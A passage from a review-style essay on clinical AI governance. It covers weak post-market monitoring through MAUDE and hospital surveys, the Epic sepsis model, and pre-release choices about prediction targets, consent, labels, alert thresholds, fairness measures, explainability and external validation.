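This arrangement suits a device that fails visibly, such as a pump that stops, much better than one whose accuracy falls. In the earlier example, a hospital sees 400 brain bleeds a year and uses AI to flag them. At 85% sensitivity the AI misses 60 bleeds, and at 75% it misses 100. Nobody looking at one of those 100 scans could tell whether it was among the 60 expected misses or the 40 extra ones. The hospital might report a miss that injured a patient, if somebody connected the injury with the AI, but the rules call for reports of individual events, not rates. Price concludes that even a perfectly working MAUDE would hold only a fraction of the information needed for monitoring.

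Monitoring of clinical AI is imperfect. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports linked to AI devices between 2010 and 2023. According to Price, 98% of them concerned five devices, although the FDA had authorised 950 by August 2024. Most described the problem only as a "malfunction", and many lacked basic facts such as the date, the place or the reporter's occupation.

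The five devices aren't necessarily the most dangerous. Their makers may report more diligently, or doctors may use them on far more patients. MAUDE can't settle this because it counts reports, and calculating a rate also requires the number of patients each device was used on. It is more worrying that all the other devices together produced only 2% of the reports.

Jessica Handley and colleagues similarly found in *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (2024) that the reports lacked detail specific to algorithms. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the model made a mistake, received a poor image or gave a correct answer that a doctor misread. The coding scheme may be part of the problem. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts MAUDE reports with an international scheme that has 27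 top-level categories of device problem, including one for software that groups AI with ordinary programs.

David Lyell and colleagues found in *More than Algorithms* (2023) that most reports about AI devices described technical faults, but problems with how people used a device were four times as likely to harm a patient. A hospital that tracked only the accuracy of outputs would miss many of these usage problems.

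Reports of harm from medical software are rare. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 215 reports for products classed as software among 5.1 million for all devices from 2015 to 2019. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices cleared up to July 2023, found reported adverse events for 5.2% of them and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates were lower than those for other devices cleared through the same FDA pathway. AI devices may be safer because few of them touch the patient, but that is also a reason for their harms to go unreported. When software misses a tumour, the harm occurs months later and through a doctor's decision, so people may not trace it back to the software.

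### Late reports and early recalls

Many reports also arrive late. In *Late Adverse Event Reporting from Medical Device Manufacturers* (2025), Alexander Everhart and colleagues studied reports on medical devices generally. According to Price's summary, manufacturers filed almost a third of the reports late, and most of those were more than six months overdue.

Branden Lee and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), found that 43.4% of AI device recalls came within a year of clearance. According to Price, frequent causes include faulty software, poor fit with clinical routines and worse performance than in development.

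The 43.4% is a share of recalls, not of devices, and most AI devices have never been recalled. It probably also exaggerates how early problems appear, because the number of authorised devices has grown so fast that many have been on the market for only a year or two, and any later recalls haven't happened yet. Still, the early recalls mean that testing before release missed some faults, and also that somebody found those faults fairly quickly afterwards.

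### What hospitals say they do

Of the US hospitals that used predictive models, 58.1% monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). The paper analysed an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. The figure is often repeated as if it applied to all US hospitals.

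The association sent the survey to the chief executive of every US hospital and asked that whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology answer it. Chang and colleagues, who used the same data, put the response rate among non-federal acute care hospitals at 51%. One question asked what share of the hospital's models had undergone "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring" with local data. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 58% answered all or most, about 20% some or few, and 18% didn't know, which leaves about 3% that answered none.

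The wording sets a low bar, because a hospital that checked each model once, a month after switching it on, could give the same answer as one that tests sensitivity every week. The question also didn't cover which measures the hospital used or whether it ever acted on them. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) cites Huang and colleagues for the claim that most of the hospitals that did monitor lacked continuous drift detection. The survey questions on evaluation, which Chang and colleagues reproduce, don't mention drift.

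The true rate could be higher or lower than 58%. Huang and colleagues warn that managers may overstate what their hospitals do. They also found that the hospitals that didn't reply tended to be smaller, more rural and less often part of a larger system. Both research teams gave extra weight to replies from hospitals similar to those that didn't reply, which helps only to the extent that the two groups are alike. On the other hand, some of the 18% who didn't know may work at hospitals where a clinical department monitors its own tools without telling the information officer.

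*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports a lower figure from the same survey. Its sample also includes hospitals whose models were not built into the health record, and 53.3% of the sample monitored most or all of their models. About a third of the hospitals neither checked most of their models for accuracy or bias nor monitored most of them after release.

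Resources make a clear difference, as the percentages from Chang and colleagues show:

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Of those, monitors all or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 65% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 56% |
| For-profit | 69% | 81% |
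| Uses the leading health-records vendor | 90% | 63% |
| Uses another vendor | 50% | 49% |

Apart from ownership, the widest gap is between independent hospitals and those in a system, which can share one team of analysts among many sites. Sharing may also explain for-profit hospitals' high figure, if a few large chains monitor centrally and each of their hospitals reports it, but the survey can't confirm this. Size alone matters less than one might expect, since a third of the largest hospitals also didn't report monitoring most of their models.

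An earlier round of the survey, from 2023, covered local checks of accuracy and bias but not monitoring. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that such checks were more common at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that had built their own models. The researchers, led by Paige Nong, suggested that hospitals might skip the checks for reasons including cost, a lack of technical staff, underestimation of the harm and a belief that nobody requires them.

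### Newer tools and other countries

The survey's 2025 round shows that hospitals have rapidly gained more AI to monitor. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, most often to draft notes from recorded consultations. The share using generative AI tools built into the health record roughly doubled in a year, from 31.5% to 61%. They examined which tools hospitals use and who makes them, but not monitoring, so the 2024 figures are still the latest national data on monitoring and describe hospitals before most of this growth.

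In 2024, Everson and colleagues found that hospitals that monitored most of their predictive models were about as likely as other hospitals to be using generative AI (40.4% versus 39.4%). However, the hospitals that monitored were much more likely to be planning to adopt it within a year. They may have wanted to work out how to check it first, but the survey didn't cover their reasons.

Comparable national figures from outside the United States are hard to find. Most existing work is limited to particular sites, as with the British trial of monitoring software for chest X-rays and the Canadian PACS-AI platform.

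Two literature reviews from 2026 suggest that hospitals have published little about monitoring clinical AI. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases for studies of clinical AI after development and included 18. Only some followed a system that was guiding care. The rest covered silent trials, statistical methods, robustness tests or how hospitals organise oversight. The studies of systems in use came mainly from rich countries and leaned towards radiology. The team did not systematically search regulators' databases or hospitals' and vendors' own reports, so it will have missed monitoring that nobody wrote up for a journal.

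*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), the same group's other review, covers 25 earlier reviews. These consistently recommended monitoring after release but rarely agreed on which measures to use, how bad a result should be before someone acts, or what to do then. Their agreement that monitoring is needed is also weaker evidence than it seems because, as the team points out, the reviews may draw on many of the same papers.

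### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's first sepsis model was already in wide use when Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of it in 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. El Arab and colleagues list the model's failings as poor discrimination (it was bad at ranking patients by risk), poor calibration, low sensitivity compared with ordinary care at the time, and a potentially heavy burden of alerts. They cite the test as evidence that strong results reported by a developer or vendor may not hold in practice.

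MAUDE was unlikely to reveal this problem, because many sepsis tools ran outside FDA review and a missed case of sepsis looks the same whether or not software was monitoring the patient. A comparison of the model's scores with patient outcomes exposed it. Any hospital with the model could have made that comparison from its own records. Some may have done so privately, since nothing required them to publish the results.

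The second version of Epic's model did better in the 2026 study of four health systems. But the hour-by-hour results from Tufts were much weaker, so it's unclear how much better the new model is in clinical use.

Some organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the critical test. They may have checked it on their own patients and either been satisfied or changed how they used it, or they may never have checked it. No public record shows which of these each organisation did, and a patient at one of those hospitals would have had no way of finding out.

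### Who pays and who finds out

Price explains weak monitoring largely in economic terms. The law requires companies and hospitals to report certain events, but a hospital gains little from tracking performance more broadly or sharing what it finds. Insurers rarely pay for the equipment and staff involved. Poorer hospitals may therefore be unable to afford continuous monitoring, and even hospitals that can afford it may have no financial reason to do it.

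Price cites a 2017 estimate by Mark Sendak and colleagues that validating one kidney model and integrating it into a hospital's routine would cost $90,000, compared with more than $215,000 to develop such a model. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals using AI used it for an average of 9.4 of the 16 purposes listed. At $90,000 each, initial validation and integration would cost about $850,000, before any monitoring. This total is rough because the estimate is old, some tools are much simpler to check than others, and software can now do part of the work. But it helps explain why a small independent hospital might accept the vendor's figures.

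The benefits of monitoring also go largely to others. When one hospital finds that a product misses disease in older patients, the vendor and every other hospital using the product could learn from it, but the first hospital bears the whole cost. Economists would therefore expect too little monitoring even if every hospital cared about safety.

Price would require companies and hospitals to share much more about how their systems perform, including what works well. Price doubts the objection that hospitals will put less effort into improving AI if competitors can copy the results for free, reasoning that hospitals mostly want these systems to work for their own patients, and that finding a better way to use an alert takes few resources compared with inventing the alert. Price also suggests that Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, could pay for AI use only if hospitals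 report how it performs.

That proposal would address the incentive problem more directly than simply requiring hospitals to report, but the payment terms would need some care. If payment depended on good results, hospitals would have a reason to choose flattering measures, whereas payment for reporting alone would not reward them for hiding a decline. An independent hospital that can't afford to measure anything would also need the money before it could report.

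A hospital that finds a problem with an AI system may not know whom to tell. According to Price, unless the system has caused a reportable injury, there is no obvious way to share that it works badly for one group of patients or fits poorly with how nurses work. Some hospitals are also unsure where their models came from, and Huang and colleagues found that this share rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024.

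Large vendors are better placed to see patterns. Epic's Cosmos system gathers de-identified records from many health systems and uses them to predict how similar patients will fare. Only customers who contribute data can use it. Price thinks this shows that learning across hospitals is possible, but objects to one company receiving most of the benefit. A vendor also has a commercial incentive to limit how widely it shares problems with its own products.

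### Poor practice or an unworkable method?

Some reports to MAUDE are vague because nobody had to write better ones, and an independent hospital with no analysts hasn't tested whether monitoring works. The record therefore doesn't show that monitoring can't protect patients. Rules, money and shared staff could improve the reports and let such hospitals monitor their AI.

When researchers have properly checked clinical AI in use, they have found problems. Conteh and colleagues describe an AI tool for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays that had an AUC above 0.95 on public data sets. Ju Sun and colleagues then followed it in working hospitals for 19 weeks and measured an AUC of about 0.70, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74 in different periods. Monitoring measured this large shortfall within months. The 2021 test of Epic's model came much later than patients needed, but it too found a fault by comparing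 predictions with outcomes.

Existing evidence doesn't show that better-funded monitoring would succeed. There are only a handful of live studies, mostly from well-resourced radiology departments, and they can't establish how a rural hospital would fare with the same tools. A fair test would check whether hospitals that monitor well stop harmful systems sooner than hospitals that don't. No amount of funding would remove failures that leave predictions and recorded outcomes in agreement, such as a badly chosen target.

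A developer or regulator who relies on hospitals to catch a model's faults after release is assuming that the hospitals will monitor it. In 2024, only 38% of independent hospitals with predictive AI said that they monitored most of their models. A product meant for these hospitals needs either stronger evidence before release or someone else to monitor it.

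## Which decisions about data and design must be made before release?

Before a hospital starts using a sepsis alert, the developer has already decided what the alert predicts, which patients' records it was trained on and what kind of model it is. The hospital can adjust some of these choices later, but it can't redo most of them, however well it monitors the alert. Each is also an ethical choice, even if the developer thought of it as purely technical.

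### What to predict

The choice of prediction target determines which patients' needs the system will detect. Obermeyer and colleagues traced racial bias in a US algorithm to the decision to predict the cost of care instead of illness. They compared possible targets when the algorithm was already in use, but a developer could make the same comparison before release. The developer would first write down which decision the prediction will inform and what matters to the clinicians making it. They would then train a model on each measurable candidate target, using the same records, and see which patients each model ranks highest. If the rankings differ a lot, somebody has to justify the choice of target.

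Even a sensible target can be too narrow. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche et al., 2025) describes METHAD, an algorithm meant to help hospital staff with moral dilemmas such as whether to go ahead with a treatment. The team thought it would be wrong to consider only how long the treatment might extend a patient's life, so the algorithm also uses estimates of quality of life afterwards. Omitting such a factor is hard to fix later, because users can't enter information for which the algorithm has no input field. Willem and colleagues therefore list every factor that might matter and then remove the unimportant ones. This is a good way to find omissions, but each extra field means collecting more information about patients, so leaving the list long reduces their privacy.

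Patients may also disagree with the developer about the target. Bechtel, Buyx and Zimmermann (2026), in *Implications for Care Relationships in Technology-Supported Stroke Rehabilitation*, interviewed 13 stroke patients and seven physical therapists about PhysioMio, a wearable device that tracks muscle activity during rehabilitation. Some patients cared more about their cognitive abilities than their movement. Others wanted to go home quickly, even if their recovery suffered somewhat. A device that judged progress by muscle activity alone could rate these patients as doing badly even when they were getting what they wanted.

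### Whose records, and with what permission

A developer needs permission to use patients' records before training starts, because deleting a record afterwards doesn't remove what the model learned from it. Doctors can't make up for missing permission by using the system carefully. Gundersen and Bærøe make this point in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2022) about algorithms whose design violated the privacy of patients in the training data.

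Developers don't always know what permission they have to use patient data. *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (Fantus, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups with 13 people who build medical AI at five US academic institutions. One participant said that teams weren't always sure whether they had full consent or could reuse patient data for another purpose. The sample is too small to show how common this uncertainty is, but developers should be able to look up what permission they have.

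For *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ulizio, Dua and colleagues spoke to 19 people at the Texas Medical Center in Houston, including clinicians, developers and patient advocates. The developers said that administrative hurdles kept them from using data the hospitals already held. Some of these hurdles are probably needless, but others may be how a hospital checks that patients agreed or that a review board waived consent. A developer who doesn't know the terms of consent can't tell which hurdles are needless.

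A written record of each data set's origin would help with both problems. It would state who approved its use, for which purposes, and how the developer handled patients who opted out. Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, recommend existing formats such as datasheets, which document a data set, and model cards, which document a trained model.

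The developer also decides how much data the product will collect once it is in use. PhysioMio's developers had expected patients to wear the device all day, since they thought all the data would be interesting. Bechtel and colleagues found that patients didn't want to, and that both patients and therapists worried about having more data than they could use. The developers decided to summarise everyday movement and record detail only during exercises. This arguably protects patients better than a consent form for constant detailed tracking would, because the therapist never receives detailed data on everyday movement.

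### Who is missing or mislabelled

A developer checking whether a data set represents the intended patients should count cases of the disease as well as people, because a small group can have too few cases to test the model on. The same problem can arise in monitoring. Sometimes the imbalance between groups is obvious. Ihaddouchen and colleagues mention an application for detecting skin conditions in which fewer than 4% of the training images came from people with dark skin.

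Checking one characteristic at a time can hide poor performance for a particular group. Willem and colleagues report tests of models that look for abnormalities on chest X-rays. The performance gap between men and women was larger among older patients, which left older women at a particular disadvantage. Separate averages for each sex and each age group would have understated this. The relevant characteristic may also not be demographic. *Beyond the algorithm* (Cano Abadía and Goisauf, 2026) cites international guidelines under which developers should look for sources of bias specific to each application, such as breast density in AI for breast cancer.

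If the data include too few patients from a group, the developer can collect more or limit the product to patients for whom there is enough evidence. Any limit needs to be stated where users will see it. In a project on AI for dermatology and radiology, Willem and colleagues used model cards to structure workshops about what a model was for and where it might fail. They reported the results in the limitations section of a published paper and attached the model card. But if the tool works, limiting its use is a poor permanent solution because the excluded patients go without it.

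Mislabelled records are harder to find than missing ones. Suppose hospital records capture 90% of true sepsis cases in one group of patients but only 70% in another, because clinicians are slower to suspect infection in the second group. If a patient from each group has a true risk of 12%, a model trained on these records will estimate the first patient's risk at 10.8% and the second's at 8.4%. An alert set to fire above 10% will fire only for the first patient. Both estimates would look correct if the model were tested on more records from the same hospital.

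To look for this, a developer can ask clinicians to relabel a random sample of records without seeing the original labels, then compare how often the old and new labels disagree in each group. Relabelling takes expensive staff time, and it won't catch every error. If nobody suspected an infection, nobody ordered the test that would have confirmed it, so the record contains little evidence for the reviewing clinician to use. For some conditions, the developer would have to test a sample of patients to check the labels.

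### How bad a missed case is

An alert has to fire at some level of risk, and the data alone can't determine that level. Let p be a patient's risk of sepsis. If the alert fires, the chance that it is a false alarm is 1 − p. If it stays silent, the chance of a missed case is p. Count a false alarm as one unit of harm and a missed case as k units. Firing does less harm on average when:

1 − p < k × p

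which rearranges to:

p > 1 / (1 + k)

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the alert should fire above a risk of 10%. Among 100 patients at exactly 10% risk, staying silent would miss 10 cases, which is as bad as the 90 false alarms that firing would cause. People who agree completely about the model's accuracy could still need different thresholds. Someone who thinks a missed case is 99 times as bad should set the threshold at 1%, while someone who thinks it is only four times as bad should set it at 20%.

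Anyone who sets an alert threshold is judging how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, even if they don't think about it. In the silent trial at Tufts, 14.5% of the alerts at a threshold of 25 were true. Patients who only just crossed the threshold presumably had a lower risk than that average, so a hospital that used it would be acting as if a missed case were at least six times as bad as a false alarm.

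The formula requires a true probability. Epic's score isn't one, so a hospital has to work out what risk each score represents among its own patients. The formula also assumes that a true alert prevents the harm, but a late one may prevent very little. Finally, it treats every false alarm as equally harmful. Clinicians in the study by Ulizio and colleagues described learning what to click to get past sepsis alerts, and one said that the alert had lost everyone's trust. If each false alarm makes staff more likely to ignore the next true one, each additional false alarm does more harm than the last, which is a reason to set the threshold higher.

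One physician in the same study said that clinicians have to define the thresholds, decide what to do when a patient crosses one, and settle how often they are willing to be wrong. That order makes sense because the harm of a false alarm depends on what the alert prompts. An extra blood test is much less harmful than a course of antibiotics.

### Which fairness measure to meet

A developer who wants an alert to treat two groups equally has to choose whether to equalize sensitivity, precision or the false-positive rate. Equal sensitivity gives patients with the condition the same chance of being flagged in both groups. Equal precision means that the same share of alerts is correct in each group. Equal false-positive rates give patients without the condition the same chance of a false alarm in both groups.

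If the condition is more common in one group, an imperfect alert generally can't satisfy all three. Suppose the alert has a precision of 50% and a sensitivity of 80% in both groups, and the condition affects 10% of group A and 20% of group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 200 |
| True alerts (80% of those patients) | 80 | 160 |
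| False alarms (equal to true alerts at 50% precision) | 80 | 160 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 8.9% | 20% |

A healthy patient in group B is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm. With b as the base rate, the share of the group that has the condition, the general formula is:

false-positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × sensitivity

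If the alert has the same precision and sensitivity in both groups, its false-positive rates can match only if the base rates match or the alert never gives a false alarm. More training data might narrow the gap by making the alert more accurate, but the conflict would remain as long as the alert gave any false alarms.

Matching the false-positive rates by lowering group B's to 8.9%, while keeping precision at 50%, would limit the alert to 71 false alarms and 71 true alerts per 1,000 people in that group. Sensitivity in group B would fall from 80% to 36%, and the alert would miss 89 more sick patients per 1,000 people.

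Which fairness measure matters most depends on what each error does to the patient. For sepsis, a missed case can be fatal and a false alarm usually isn't, so there is a good case for putting equal sensitivity first. Unequal false-positive rates would be a more serious problem in the US software that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, because some patients have lost their medication or their doctor as a result of a score.

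The base rates also need checking, since they come from the same imperfect labels. Because the false-positive rate depends on the base rate, an alert that meets a fairness measure on the developer's data may fail it at a hospital with different patients. Cano Abadía and Goisauf cite Judy Gichoya and colleagues' warning that relying on metrics alone can miss systemic inequities. For example, an alert could meet all three measures and still be available only in wealthy hospitals.

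### Whether to use an opaque model at all

The developer can sometimes avoid opacity by choosing an interpretable model, one that a person can follow from input to output, such as a short decision tree. Otherwise, the developer can build an opaque model and add a tool that explains its outputs afterwards. One such tool, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Another, SHAP, estimates how much each input moved a patient's score above or below the average. If the average risk is 10% and a patient's is 30%, SHAP might attribute 12 of the extra 20 percentage points to a blood test, five to heart rate and three to age.

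Hatherley and colleagues set out the case against these tools before defending them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that the explanations such tools produce must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the original model and could replace it. Rudin also objects that a saliency map shows which parts of an image the model uses but not how it uses them.

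Some experiments support the critics. Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that explanation tools could produce reassuring explanations even for models that had never been trained. They later found that the tools may fail to reveal when a model relies on a spurious correlation. Other researchers found that explanations sometimes made people defer more to the machine, or made people and AI perform worse together than without explanations.

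Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations on the grounds that they can be useful without being faithful. Their best evidence is a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays with AI help. Those who also saw saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's output. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Another study, by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if its inputs changed.

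They also argue that critics hold AI to a higher standard than people. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and medicine relies on those reasons anyway. But in a footnote they describe a problem with this, using the example of a manager who blames a lack of money for rejecting a proposal but really fears losing influence. Lack of money may be a good reason to say no, but finding the money wouldn't change the manager's mind. An AI explanation could mislead a doctor in the same way. If SHAP attributes a high sepsis score mainly to one blood test, the doctor may repeat the test and expect a normal result to lower the score. Developers can check before release whether a normal result would lower it.

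The two sides are partly answering different questions. Senoner's result supports showing saliency maps to radiologists doing that task. It doesn't help an assessor who wants to know whether a model has learned to detect chest drains instead of collapsed lungs, and Adebayo's results suggest that the maps might not reveal this. An interpretable model is better for this purpose because the assessor can see what it uses to make its predictions.

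London objects to giving up accuracy for a model that is easier to understand. A developer can measure the difference in accuracy by building an interpretable model and an opaque one and comparing them. If they perform equally well, it's hard to see what justifies the opaque one. If the interpretable model misses three more cases in every 100, somebody has to decide whether being able to inspect it is worth those missed cases, which is again a judgement about harm.

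A developer who chooses an opaque model still has to decide what clinicians will see. Cano Abadía and Goisauf interviewed 13 people, including developers, clinicians and patient representatives, mostly through EuCanImage, a European cancer-imaging project. The professionals were more interested in the criteria behind a decision than in the model's inner workings, and how much detail they needed depended on their role. One engineer said a confidence interval would serve a doctor better. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making clinicians record their own judgement, or wait 30 seconds, before the AI's answer appears, so that they think about the case first.

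### How often developers address these questions

The broadest evidence comes from the systematic review by Ihaddouchen and colleagues, which covers research on hospital AI up to December 2023. They looked for six ethical principles published by the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2021. Of 4,770 records, they included 673 publications that mentioned at least one of the principles, and judged whether each discussed them in depth or only briefly. Only 44 of the publications developed a specific clinical AI application:

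| Principle | Discussed in depth, all 673 publications | Discussed in depth, 44 development studies |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusiveness and equity | 49% | 36% |
| Transparency and explainability | 45% | 48% |
| Autonomy | 42% | 27% |
| Responsibility and accountability | 29% | 7% |
| Well-being and safety | 26% | 11% |
| Responsiveness and sustainability | 6% | 0% |

Developers paid the most attention to transparency, which they can treat as a technical problem, and much less to who is accountable for the system. The team concludes that development studies acknowledged ethical principles but rarely put them into practice. The WHO's guidance doesn't seem to have broadened the discussion, since publications covered an average of two principles in depth both before and after it appeared.

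The review left out studies that didn't mention ethics at all, so the true picture is probably worse in that respect. But developers can also do careful work on labels or consent without describing it in ethical terms, so the review may have missed some good practice. It also provides little evidence about products in use, because none of the 44 applications had got further than real-time testing outside the clinical workflow, and most were at much earlier stages.

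### Working with ethicists from the start

One participant in focus groups run by Fantus and colleagues had studied ethics at medical school but began to think seriously about the ethics of machine learning only when a journal's reviewers raised it. By the time a paper is under review, the team has already chosen its data and built its model. In embedded ethics, ethicists work with developers throughout a project to raise these questions earlier.

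*Embedded ethics* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2022) recommends that an ethicist ideally be a dedicated member of the team from planning through testing. If a project can't afford that, an outside ethicist should join its meetings regularly. Developers shouldn't wait until they notice a problem to call an ethicist, because they may miss it. The ethicist should say which ethical theory an argument relies on, and should not assume that technology is the best way to meet the need. The team should agree at the start how to handle disagreements and who makes the final decision. This may be the lead developer.

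Willem and colleagues describe nine methods they have used in seven projects since 2019, when they first tried the approach at the Technical University of Munich. To understand a project, the ethicists review the literature, map who has a stake in it, observe the developers at work and interview them. They hold focus groups and interviews with people outside the team, such as patients. They also analyse bias, run workshops and publish results with the engineers.

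These methods have revealed things that developers had missed. In a project on brain implants, observation showed that researchers hadn't fully considered what happens when a trial ends, such as who maintains the device. The ethicists concluded that such trials need exit plans. In a project on care robots, nursing students suggested uses for the robots that the researchers hadn't considered.

PhysioMio is one of the clearer cases of ethicists changing a product. Besides reducing the detail that therapists receive, the developers dropped a plan to compare patients with one another and decided to compare each patient only with their own starting point. Some of the patients Bechtel and colleagues interviewed had feared that comparisons with others would be unfair, but others had found the idea reassuring and so lost something by the change. The patients had only seen pictures and heard descriptions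 of an early sensor prototype, and they may feel differently once they use the device.

None of these studies shows that embedded ethics produces better systems, because none compared projects that had an ethicist with similar projects that didn't, or measured whether patients fared better. Cano Abadía and Goisauf, who recommend involving ethicists and social scientists in every phase from design to use, say their data don't prove that this is the only approach. Much of the evidence also comes from the people who developed the method. Alena Buyx, for example, is an author of the original proposal, the review of seven projects and the PhysioMio study.

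Methods that need fewer resources have similar gaps in their evidence. *Machine learning for precision medicine* describes group exercises in which developers imagined themselves as patients affected by their own tools. The participants became more aware of the people their decisions affected, and several said their perspective had shifted. A follow-up study would need to test whether they then designed anything differently.

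A large research funder could test embedded ethics properly by randomly assigning ethicists to some of the projects it supports. Independent reviewers who don't know which projects had an ethicist could then look for faults such as an unjustified target or a missing group of patients. The test would be worth doing because embedded ethics is expensive. Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time post throughout a project, but acknowledge that many projects can't afford it, particularly in poorer countries.

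An ethicist may also have little power. McLennan and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could reduce the role to ethics washing, and cite Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as an example of the extreme power differences ethicists can face. They expect regulation or certification to be necessary in some cases. Developers in the study by Ulizio and colleagues liked the idea of a dedicated ethics specialist, similar to a team's security specialist. But the engineer who picks the label may then assume that ethics is someone else's job.

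### Who should make these decisions

Some computer scientists want to build ethical values into algorithms. Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, for example, propose giving an algorithm precise definitions of fairness and privacy and making sure that it obeys them. Gundersen and Bærøe accept that designers have to deal with some problems, including privacy and skewed data, but they don't think good design is enough to make medical AI ethical.

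They object partly because designers may end up making judgements that doctors would normally make with their patients. For example, if designers make an algorithm very sensitive to early signs of disease, it will produce many false positives, and doctors may be unable to correct for this. The designers have then decided how much overdiagnosis is acceptable. Doctors may also come to think that an algorithm whose ethics have been approved needs no further ethical thought from them.

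A designer also has to choose one exact definition of fairness to program it. Any choice leaves some patients with a reasonable complaint, because sensitivity, precision and false-positive rates conflict. Gundersen and Bærøe think that people have to interpret values like fairness case by case, which a designer far from the clinic can't do.

Doctors can't take sole responsibility for ethics, since they can't undo a privacy violation or see a bias hidden in the training data. Gundersen and Bærøe therefore favour collaboration. Doctors and bioethicists would help design the system, including its balance of false positives and false negatives. Designers would help doctors interpret outputs, such as a 70% probability of pneumonia, and doctors would report back on how the system affects care. Gundersen and Bærøe also want a wider public debate about technology that could transform the relationship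 between doctors and patients.

This is a good reply to the worry that engineers will take over doctors' judgements, but it is weaker for patients, because under the collaborative model doctors tell designers what patients need, based on their conversations with patients. The PhysioMio interviews suggest that asking patients directly is worthwhile, since patients objected to wearing the device all day and the developers hadn't expected this.

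Developers can also leave some decisions to users, as Epic does with the alert threshold, or let a system take in a patient's values, as Pozzi and Durán propose. The clinic gets to make these judgements only if users know that they are theirs to make, so a developer who supplies a default threshold should state the ratio of harms it implies.

Other decisions must be made before release. Changing what the model predicts requires new labels and a new model, and adding a missing group requires finding more patients. If a hospital discovers after release that the developer never had permission to use the records, it can stop using the model, but it is too late to ask those patients for permission in advance.

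## What can testing before release show, and where does it fall short?

Tests before release range from the cheapest, which show whether a model can predict the labels in old records, to the most expensive, which show whether patients do better. A developer can truthfully report success at predicting labels without knowing whether the model helps patients.

### Old records, from the same hospital and from others

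Developers usually begin by testing the model on held-out data, which are records they set aside before training. A good result is evidence that the model learned patterns that also hold for other patients from the same source. No patient's records should be in both the training and test data, because the model can then do well by recognising that patient's X-rays. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) therefore kept all the images from each identified patient in the same set in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*.

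Held-out records come from the same scanners, staff and years as the training records, so testing on them can't expose a model that depends on any of these. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, suggest making the test harder by training on older records and testing on recent ones, or training at one hospital and testing at another. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* tested a chest X-ray model on US veterans and found that performance differed more between study years than between any other subgroups the researchers compared.

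Bakumenko and colleagues also want developers to check the model's calibration, test how well it works when measurements are missing, and decide when it should give no answer. They say this work prepares a system for clinicians to evaluate, but only studies with clinicians can show that they find it useful.

External validation means testing a model at a hospital that contributed nothing to its training. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies of AI that identifies which standard view an ultrasound image shows. Only 27 included external validation. In those studies, accuracy typically fell by about six percentage points at the new hospital, and in a quarter of them it fell by about 12 points or more.

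A model's accuracy can fall like this even when it works equally well for each kind of patient at both hospitals, if the second has more of the difficult kind. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients with one illness and 70% of patients with several. At a hospital where 80% of patients have one illness, it is right 86% of the time. At a hospital where only 30% do, it is right 76% of the time.

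*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes a way to separate the two explanations. The method scores how closely each outside patient resembles the patients the model was built on, then measures performance on the close matches alone. If the model does badly even on those, it is unreliable for the patients it was meant for. If it does badly only on the others, the hospital learns the model's limits. With each of four hospitals in the study as the outside site, the ordinary test showed a gap that people would often count against the model, while the matched results were more nuanced.

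The choice of measure also limits what anyone can conclude from testing. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection*, a review of models for intensive care, found AUCs from about 0.81 to 0.99, but the studies it covered did not consistently report false alerts or sensitivity at a set threshold. A hospital could not work out from those studies how often a model would trigger an alert.

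### What device makers disclose about groups

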